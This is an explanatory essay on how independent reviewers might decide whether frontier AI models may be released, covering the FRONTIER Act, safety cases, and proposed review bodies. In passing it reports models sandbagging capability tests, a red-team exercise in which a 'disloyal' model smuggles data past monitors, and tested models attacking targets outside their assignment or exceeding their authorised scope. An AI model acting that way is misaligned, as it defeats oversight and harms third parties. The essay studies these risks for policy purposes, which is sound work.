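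Kenneth Rogoff proposed a similar solution for monetary policy in 1985. He showed that a government can do better by appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But the banker shouldn't care only about inflation, or he would do too little in a slump. The equivalent for AI is a reviewer who gives safety more weight than the developer would on the day of release but still considers the downsides of delay, because a reviewer who cared only about safety would never approve anything. If the developer can dismiss the reviewer after an unwelcome finding, its commitment isn't binding.

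The comparison with central banks fails in two ways. Many central banks have an agreed target, often 2 per cent inflation, and statisticians publish new price figures every month. If inflation stays at 6 per cent for two years, everyone can see the bank has missed its target. There is no agreed limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe from an AI model, and catastrophes are too rare to show whether a reviewer is doing well.

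Suppose a careless reviewer approves models that each carry a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a careful one approves only models with a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten approvals, the careless reviewer has about an 82 per cent chance of having had no catastrophe, against 99 per cent for the careful one, so a clean record is weak evidence of good judgement. Rogoff's argument supports taking the decision away from the developer, but it doesn't justify giving a reviewer of AI models as much freedom as a central bank has.

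### What delegation costs

A developer that hands over the decision no longer knows for certain when it can sell its model. In the simple case, one reviewer might accept the safeguards with extra monitoring, while another insists on the full six weeks. The developer has to plan for both, and a smaller company may be less able to afford the wait.

The review body may also drift from its agreed purpose. A body set up to prevent mass-casualty attacks might start to rule on political bias or job losses because those get more public attention. It might also come to see its task as keeping releases on schedule. The parties accepted each other's commitments on the understanding that the reviewer would settle one kind of question, and they have less reason to keep cooperating if it settles others.

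The most serious objection concerns legitimacy. Suppose two reviewers agree that releasing a model six weeks early would bring $150 million in benefits and a 1 per cent chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. One reviewer counts every dollar equally, so she compares the benefits with an expected damage of $100 million and would approve the release. The other counts catastrophic losses double, because they fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Her weighted figure for the damage is $200 million, so she would hold the model back. They agree on the facts, and technical expertise doesn't qualify either of them to choose the weights for everyone else. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk requires this kind of judgement, and private reviewers would be the first to make it.

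Without a review body, however, the developer's executives would make the same judgement. The public didn't elect them either, and they profit from release. This is a good answer to people who would leave the decision with the company, but not to those who want elected politicians to make it. Politicians could partly answer the objection by setting the level of risk that the public should tolerate and leaving experts to judge whether a model stays below it. But they may be reluctant to say how many deaths are acceptable, and when estimates are very uncertain, the experts will still have to choose how cautious to be.

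### Limits on the reviewer

A narrow mandate is the simplest way to keep a review body from drifting. It also leaves experts fewer value judgements to make, although harms outside the mandate then need another forum. Publishing the reasons for each ruling makes later rulings more predictable, because the next developer can see what the reviewer meant by "adequate", and after enough similar cases the reasons begin to work like a rule.

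The FRONTIER Act sets several other limits on its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would have to give written reasons for a final order and notify Congress within three days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts, and the developer could challenge the order in federal court.

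These protections are weaker at the start. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, three days longer than the six-week delay in the simple case. Until the order became final, the developer could seek a hearing only from the Secretary, unless it had a constitutional claim. If the risk were grave enough for such an order, all six weeks could pass before a judge reviewed the reasons for it. A fuller appeal at this stage would protect the developer better, but the order could then come too late to prevent an attack.

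Expiry dates stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. They also make release the default, since the developer may go ahead when the order lapses even if nobody has fixed the problem that prompted it. That default is hard to defend when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

Elected officials also need a way to overrule the experts. If overruling them is too easy, time inconsistency returns, because a minister close to an election may want a popular model released. Canada has a sensible arrangement for its central bank. The finance minister can direct the bank's monetary policy, but only in writing and for a stated period, and the government must publish the directive. Applying the same terms to an AI reviewer would let voters see who decided to take the risk.

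## How can a review body decide whether a model may be released?

A review body that has all the test results still needs a standard for deciding whether the model may be released. Developers, regulators and researchers have proposed four main standards. Two careful reviewers who apply different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Four standards

A *capability threshold* is a level of skill at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release, or at which the developer has to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two such levels, High and Critical, for cyber and other skills. To apply a threshold, reviewers test what the model can do with its safeguards off and with the tools a serious attacker would have. This is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that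 companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions and use risk estimates to help set them. The method fails if testers underrate the model, because they gave it poor tools or because it underperformed on purpose. It also doesn't settle the simple case, where everyone agrees that the model is good at finding software flaws but disagrees about whether safeguards with one known hole are enough.

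An *absolute limit on risk* sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has treated a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of death as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate such figures for a chemical plant because pumps and valves have failure records. A new AI model has no such record, so the estimate depends on experts' guesses about attackers and defences. Risks also add up across models when the limit applies to each one separately. If five developers each release four models a year, and each model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one of that year's models causes a catastrophe is about 2 per cent. The limit also ignores benefits, so a reviewer who used nothing else would treat a model that could speed up cancer research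 the same as an equally risky one that writes advertisements.

A reviewer can instead measure *added risk*, meaning how much more dangerous the world becomes when this model joins those already available. The best evidence is a controlled comparison in which similar groups of people attempt a safe version of the same harmful task, using the new model, existing models or ordinary tools. If attackers can already get equally good help from a rival model, the six-week delay in the simple case adds little safety. But small increases add up. If a reviewer approves any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by no more than 0.2 percentage points, ten approved releases could raise it by two points. The most careless developer also sets the baseline for everyone else, because their models are compared with what it has already released.

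The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act partly prevents a developer from excusing a model's dangerous information by pointing to a rival's chatbot that also provides it. The act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can find elsewhere, but only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model". However, the same definition counts help with building a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a released model provides is public.

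Under a *balance of benefits against risks*, the reviewer approves a model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Of the four standards, only this one counts what people lose by waiting. It also needs the most evidence, because someone has to estimate both the benefits and the harm. The developer knows most about the benefits but also has the strongest reason to exaggerate them, and a large enough claimed benefit can justify almost any risk.

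A reviewer could combine these approaches. It could use a capability threshold to decide which models to examine closely, refuse any model above an absolute limit on risk, and weigh benefits only for the models that remain. This would at least stop a promise of enormous benefits from excusing an intolerable risk.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs in Britain must write them. The developer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence a reviewer can inspect.

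In the simple case, the main claim might be that selling the model to all customers keeps the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack below an agreed level. The developer could support it with three smaller claims:

- The safeguards stop nearly all harmful requests.
- Getting around them takes more time and skill than the model's help is worth to an attacker.
- Staff would notice a new way around the safeguards and close it within days.

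The known hole undermines the second claim. The developer could spend six weeks fixing it, or it could limit the main claim to customers it has vetted, who are less likely to exploit the hole and easier to trace if they do. If the developer limits the claim, the reviewer would judge a weaker claim, which the existing evidence might support.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to quantify such an argument. Testers try to evade the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer uses that figure in a model that estimates how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would do. Testing continues after release, so when someone finds a quicker way to evade the safeguards, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond. The model of attackers is the weak point, because very few people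 have tried to cause a catastrophe with AI and nobody knows how persistent attackers would be.

The argument that a model is safe has to change as models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, identifies four types. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but a developer can no longer argue it once the model passes a dangerous capability threshold. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, applies the argument from controls to a model used inside an AI company. A team of testers takes the model's side and tries to smuggle confidential data past the company's monitoring. If they rarely succeed, the developer can argue that a disloyal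 model would rarely succeed, provided the testers drew out the model's full ability to cheat.

A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a conclusion its writers had already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. An independent adviser had approved the work. AI developers could easily make the same mistake after a few uneventful releases. A reviewer can reduce this risk by assigning some of its own staff to write the case that the model is too dangerous to release, then seeing how much of it the developer can answer.

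### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this definition as the benchmark for assessments by independent verification organisations (IVOs), the reviewers licensed under the Act.

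The definition applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still be exempt because it had not yet sold anything. He would apply the definition to any company that meets either threshold.

The comparison includes every anticipated benefit, however small, but only catastrophic risks, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model enabled 30 separate break-ins that each did $100 million of damage, none of the $3 billion total would count against release.

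The definition also compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, which could let a developer skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass even if a $1 billion fix, left unmade, would cut the chance of damage to 0.1 per cent and so reduce the expected loss by $9 billion. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Adding a similar duty would improve the Act more than refining the estimates would.

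*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, is reworking the text and may go ahead without the other, Jay Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

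### A release decision in numbers

Suppose again that a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion. The two sides balance when the probability of catastrophe is

$20bn / $1,000bn = 2 per cent.

The reviewer doesn't know the true probability. Her experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is only 0.1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that the model has a serious fault and the probability is 5 per cent. If the model is sound, release is worth $20 billion minus an expected loss of $1 billion, or $19 billion. If it is faulty, the expected loss is $50 billion and release is worth −$30 billion. On average, releasing now is worth

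0.8 × $19bn + 0.2 × (−$30bn) = $9.2bn.

So release seems a good choice, and the model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test if "ensure" means that benefits exceed risks on average. But if it means that the reviewer must be confident that benefits exceed risks, a one in five chance that the harms would far outweigh the benefits would probably be too much. The definition doesn't make clear which reading is right.

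A test could do better than either immediate release or refusal. Suppose a perfect test costs $1.5 billion, including the cost of delay. If the model is sound, the developer releases it. If not, the developer keeps it back and the value is zero. The average is

0.8 × $19bn − $1.5bn = $13.7bn,

which is $4.5 billion more than releasing now. The reviewer could justify spending up to $6 billion on such a test.

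Real tests sometimes give wrong results. The table assumes that the whole $1.5 billion is the cost of a six-week delay, so that each further week costs another $0.25 billion.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release now | $9.2bn |
| Perfect test, 6 weeks | $13.7bn |
| Test that catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, 6 weeks | $11.0bn |
| Test that catches 50% of faulty models and wrongly fails 20% of sound ones, 6 weeks | $7.7bn |
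| Perfect test, 18 weeks | $10.7bn |
| Perfect test, 30 weeks | $7.7bn |

The test that catches 80 per cent is still worth having, even with a delay of up to about 13 weeks. The one that catches only half has no value, however much detail it adds to the report, because its result can't change the decision. After a model fails it, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 1.98 per cent, just under the break-even point, so a reviewer who followed the estimate would release the model anyway.

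A faulty model might also be repaired instead of being held back for ever. If a repair cost $4 billion and cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, the perfect test, followed by a repair where needed, would be worth $16.7 billion.

All these figures depend on guesses. If a catastrophe would cost $2,000 billion, releasing now is worth −$1.6 billion, so an error of a factor of two reverses the answer. No one can estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe that precisely. But even at $2,000 billion, the perfect six-week test would be worth $12.9 billion. A reviewer who didn't know which estimate was right could still conclude with some confidence that the developer should test first, which is probably the most useful thing such a calculation can provide.

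### Whose benefits count?

The $20 billion should not simply be the developer's revenue forecast. Customers pay that money, so a reviewer who added it to the value they receive would count some of the benefit twice. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether to compare the model with a rival's or with no model at all.

The decision can depend on what the reviewer compares the model with. Suppose customers could get three-quarters of the benefit from a rival's model that is already on sale. The added benefit is then $5 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.5 per cent, and releasing now is worth −$5.8 billion. But if attackers could use the rival's model too, the reviewer should also count only the added harm. If that is a quarter of the total harm, release is worth $2.3 billion and the original answer stands. The reviewer should insist on the same comparison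 for benefits and risks, because a developer would like to count all the benefits and only the added risk, which would raise the value to $17.3 billion.

Even a correct total of a model's benefits and harms doesn't show who gains and who loses. People whose hospital closes after a cyberattack aided by the model may never have used it. A reviewer could separately report the losses suffered by people who don't use the model.

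### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the simple case, the known hole in the developer's safeguards probably delays the release if the developer must show that they are adequate, but probably doesn't if the regulator must show that they are inadequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the burden of proof depends on the stage. The IVO gives its professional opinion on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, with no presumption either way. A developer that receives a bad report must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, but the Act sets no fine for inadequate safeguards alone. If the Secretary of Commerce tries to stop a model in an emergency, the Secretary must show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. Anthropic's draft bill also puts the burden on the government,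 which would have to persuade a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no incident recently disclosed by the leading developers caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so officials would have no close precedent to cite.

The burden of proof could reasonably fall on the developer before a release, when the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and on the government when it wants to withdraw a model that people already depend on. The developer's burden could be heavier if it plans to publish the model's weights.

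### From submission to reopening

The process starts when the developer submits its safety case, test results and planned release date. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has no such step, the developer decides whether to deploy and publishes a report on the model at or before release. The IVO reports on the company's safeguards as a whole at least every six months, so a new model could be on sale for months before a reviewer's report covered it, unless officials ordered an extra assessment. A body meant to settle the six-week question has to see the model sooner.

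The reviewer then needs access, and the Act requires the developer to provide the unredacted records, staff and systems that are reasonably necessary. The developer can impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. This safeguard is useful because it lets readers tell a reviewer who found no problem from one who lacked the access to check.

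A time limit protects the developer from an endless review, but its effect depends on what happens if the reviewer misses it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline. This gives officials a reason to work quickly, but it also gives the developer a reason to submit thousands of disorganised pages, so the time limit should start only when the submission is complete. At the $0.25 billion a week assumed above, a 60-day review would cost about $2.1 billion, and the test that catches 80 per cent of faulty models would still be worth that cost.

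The reviewer should send the developer a provisional ruling before its final decision, so that the company can correct errors and propose fixes. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 14 days to respond to an IVO's recommendations, and the IVO another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. The final ruling can then attach precise conditions. For example, the Act's emergency orders can cover only certain users, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing.

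An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The FRONTIER Act leaves the first hearing on an emergency order to the Secretary who issued it, although the developer would see the information behind the order. If only developers can appeal, the process can correct rulings that are too strict but not those that are too lax. Letting a public advocate or a state attorney general appeal against an approval would help balance this.

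Finally, new evidence can make an approval out of date. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because the model has shown unexpected abilities, it would have seven days to report this to the developer and the government. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO seven more to assess the response. Three weeks is quick for a regulator, but attackers can do a lot of damage in that time, so the original approval should specify which restrictions take effect as soon as someone reports a serious problem.

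### Two decisions that OpenAI made itself

In September 2026, OpenAI had to choose between releasing and delaying GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named it as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber skills. Two days later, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI was starting to give a limited set of organisations access, and that paying ChatGPT users and other customers would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

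This resembles the compromise available in the simple case, where most customers get the useful parts of the model and only vetted customers get the dangerous parts. It seems sensible if the restrictions work. An outside reviewer could have attacked the public version before release and published how often the refusals failed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. They don't show how the public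 version behaves with its filters on, but they matter for the testers who get the full functions. A reviewer could have required OpenAI to publish them before the rollout, alongside the results with the filters on.

OpenAI also plans to widen access and relax the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Before customers start pressing for more, a reviewer could specify what evidence each step requires.

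The second decision was more cautious. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release without being ordered to. But outsiders couldn't tell how often the model had exceeded its scope, what failure rate OpenAI would accept, or whether a limited release would have been safe enough. A reviewer could have checked those facts and agreed on the conditions for a later release. It could also have examined whether OpenAI's own staff could safely keep using the model.

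A reviewer would also have had reason to re-examine GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was exceeding its authorised scope, and the UK tests had found GPT-6 Astra attacking targets outside its assignment. The two models may differ enough for the older one to be safe with its restrictions in place, but the company was poorly placed to judge that alone because it had just released the model.

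## Which review bodies have been proposed, and which could stop a release?

In early December 2026, no standing body in the United States could order a developer to delay a release by six weeks. Executives, members of Congress and academics have proposed several review bodies. Some would only advise, at least at first, while others could keep a model off the market.

### Hassabis's standards body

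Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. He stepped down in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

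The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, though Hassabis doesn't say who would choose them. Industry would probably pay most of the cost, because the body would need to offer salaries that attract leading researchers and have enough computing power for large-scale tests.

The body would set minimum scores on a set of tests, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous skills in cyber and biology. It could also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its guardrails. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would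 later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

Test scores could identify a capable model that was trained efficiently enough to stay under a computing threshold. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it, and a developer that wanted to escape review could test it half-heartedly. Hassabis expects developers to want the "Frontier Lab" label because it would carry prestige. That seems plausible while review is voluntary, but less so once a failed test can block access to the US market. He would also update the tests to keep pace with the best models. If the minimum scores rose too, an older model that was still dangerous might no longer be subject to review.

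In the simple case, a 30-day review would end 12 days before the engineers expected to fix the flaw. During the voluntary stage, the review body could confirm that the flaw was serious and urge the developer to wait, but the developer could still release the model on day 31. In the later stage, the body could fail the model.

Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Federal supervision could help defend such a slowdown against an antitrust challenge. In 1975, the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise them. A standards body that Congress placed under a federal agency might be able to make a similar argument about a coordinated delay, but a purely private body could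 not.

### What the companies have planned since

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but the plan no longer included it by late September because a draft executive order to provide it had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

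The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a tentative name) would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this. The report of this plan relies on unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified it.

Certifying auditors may be the most useful of these jobs. Each signatory of the White House Accord can choose its own external auditor, so a company could hire a friendly consultancy with little experience of AI. A shared list of competent auditors could prevent that, but the companies would control the body that decides who is qualified to check them.

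The plan also lacks wide support. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is not among the three founders, argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. If Meta stayed out, it could release models while the members waited for reviews.

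Elon Musk suggested a simpler arrangement in which rival developers test each other's models before release. Rivals already have the skills and computing power that a new body would take years to acquire, and they would be motivated to find faults. But each would learn how good the others' unreleased models were, which might encourage a developer that was slightly behind to hurry. Rivals could also trade favourable reports, or exaggerate small faults to delay a competitor.

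### A federal agency with the power to block

The federal agency that Amodei wants would have the power from its first day to block releases. It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. An agency has the advantage of not depending on developers for its income or on their consent for its powers. It could order the six-week delay in the simple case even if both rivals had already released.

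Aviation also shows that five years of review can fail to prevent a serious mistake. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017. The agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, partly because it lacked the staff. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. An AI agency would have to work far faster, since developers replace their models within months, and would find it at least as hard to hire people who understand the product.

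If the White House controlled an AI regulator, a president could press it to approve a favoured company's model or delay a critic's. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes such a regulator and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing.

The government can already interrupt access to a model without a review body. In June 2026, a federal directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after officials became concerned about a reported way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The episode raised questions about what evidence the government had and who could review it. A permanent agency with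 published procedures would at least give a developer a way to contest such a directive.

Anthropic's draft bill is more cautious than its chief executive's proposal because it leaves the decision to stop a release to a federal judge. This protects developers from a partisan official. But a judge would have little time to learn the technical issues and would probably depend on the evaluators whose report began the case.

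The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA could start sooner than a new agency because it already employs some of the government's best hackers and can handle secret information about foreign attackers. The bill allows reviews of up to 60 days, which would also cover the six weeks in the simple case.

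The NSA would have a conflict of interest as a reviewer because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both. The agency reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years to use it for spying. Its method for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in 2017 attackers used it to spread the WannaCry virus, which forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. As a reviewer, the agency might delay a model's release to use it first, or stay quiet about what it had found.

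On 10 November, the Australian government announced that a new regulator would enforce binding duties on frontier developers, with technical expertise from the existing Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). To operate in Australia, developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. The government has not yet published a draft law, so it is too early to know whether the regulator could block a release.

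### Private reviewers with a government licence

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments oversee AI through *regulatory markets*. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, then license private regulators and require developers to hire one. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

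Private regulators could pay technical staff more than a ministry can and change their methods without waiting for new legislation. The IVOs that the FRONTIER Act would license are a version of this idea, but they recommend changes, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators set requirements that their clients must meet.

Competition might also make reviewers lenient, because a developer can take its business elsewhere. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. On average, the harsh report would cost it $6 million. If its licence is worth $100 million, a lenient report is more profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 6 percentage points.

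Officials would therefore need a way to catch lenient reviewers without waiting for a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let them order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. Suppose officials repeated one assessment in five, the second reviewer spotted undue leniency half the time, and the first reviewer then lost its licence. A lenient reviewer would face a 10 per cent chance of losing its licence, which would be enough to make honesty the better choice. But this only works if the second reviewer is willing to criticise the first, and both would be competing for the same few clients. Ripon Advance reports that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, describes it as focused on a "handful of companies".

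The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that developers should be free to choose an auditor that has no government licence, as they are under the White House Accord, because regulation imposed in advance tends to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation. Licensing could exclude good reviewers if officials approved only one method of testing. But without it, a developer could keep replacing auditors until one approved of its safeguards, and no official could prevent this.

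### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and audits

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July. He and his co-sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
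|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
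| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether the developer kept its promises. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The IVO assesses whether the promises are good enough, and its assessment includes models that the company uses internally. A large developer below the top tier would have the audit but no licensed reviewer to make that second assessment.

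The Act would also prevent states from adding their own requirements on frontier safety reports, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. The bill as introduced sets no later start date for this provision, so it would apply on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Unless Congress changed the timing, some state duties could end before the federal ones replacing them began.

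The wait for IVOs would be even longer. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027, officials would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If they then issued the first licence in April 2028, to an IVO able to take on a client, the largest developers would have until April 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until October 2029.

### Licences, penalties and emergency orders

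The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to run the licensing system. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would recommend fixes and check that developers made them. The developer would then choose a licensed IVO.

The rules would have to require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if the IVO

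- submitted a materially misleading or inaccurate plan, or departed from it in a way that seriously weakened its work;
- lost its independence from the industry;
- relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete;
- failed in its other duties under the Act; or
- verified models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate.

The last ground doesn't apply if the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix, and the problem remained only because the developer failed to make it. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also encourage them to write very long lists of recommendations, so they can show that they mentioned whatever later goes wrong. Officials could discourage this by asking each IVO to rank its recommendations by how much risk they would remove.

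A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. Few organisations would accept the work without some protection, since one claim could bankrupt them. But a cap on damages would have kept some of the pressure on IVOs to be careful. With near-total immunity, the main penalty for poor work would be losing the licence.

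Developers that broke the reporting, audit or access rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. In the earlier example, a developer gained $2 billion by releasing six weeks early. The maximum fine for one violation lasting those six weeks would be $42 million, about 2 per cent of that gain. A determined developer could treat one such fine as a business expense, although several violations at once would cost more and a court could order the developer to comply.

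A company's managers would have much more to lose by ignoring an emergency order. The fine would rise to $10 million a day, which is still only $420 million over six weeks. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, and few executives would risk that for an earlier release.

These orders could stop training and internal use as well as release. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making a few changes and renaming the model. Once an order became final, a court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, not because the judges assessed the danger differently.

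The Act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Given what happened to Anthropic in June, this might be the Act's most valuable protection for developers. But it applies only to that ground, and an official who wanted to avoid the procedure could cite a different one, such as foreign access to American technology.

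### Inadequate safeguards without an imminent catastrophe

An IVO might well find the safeguards inadequate because testers have found a way around them, but see no sign of an imminent catastrophe. It would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to reply to the recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven days to judge the reply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would also have to send the government a summary that included the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

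The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check whether the developer has made the fixes. But the Act doesn't expressly require the developer to make them or to hold back the model in the meantime. The developer could break the law by failing to reply or by describing its plans dishonestly. But if it truthfully replied that it would add some monitoring and release the model on Monday, it could go ahead even if the IVO called this inadequate.

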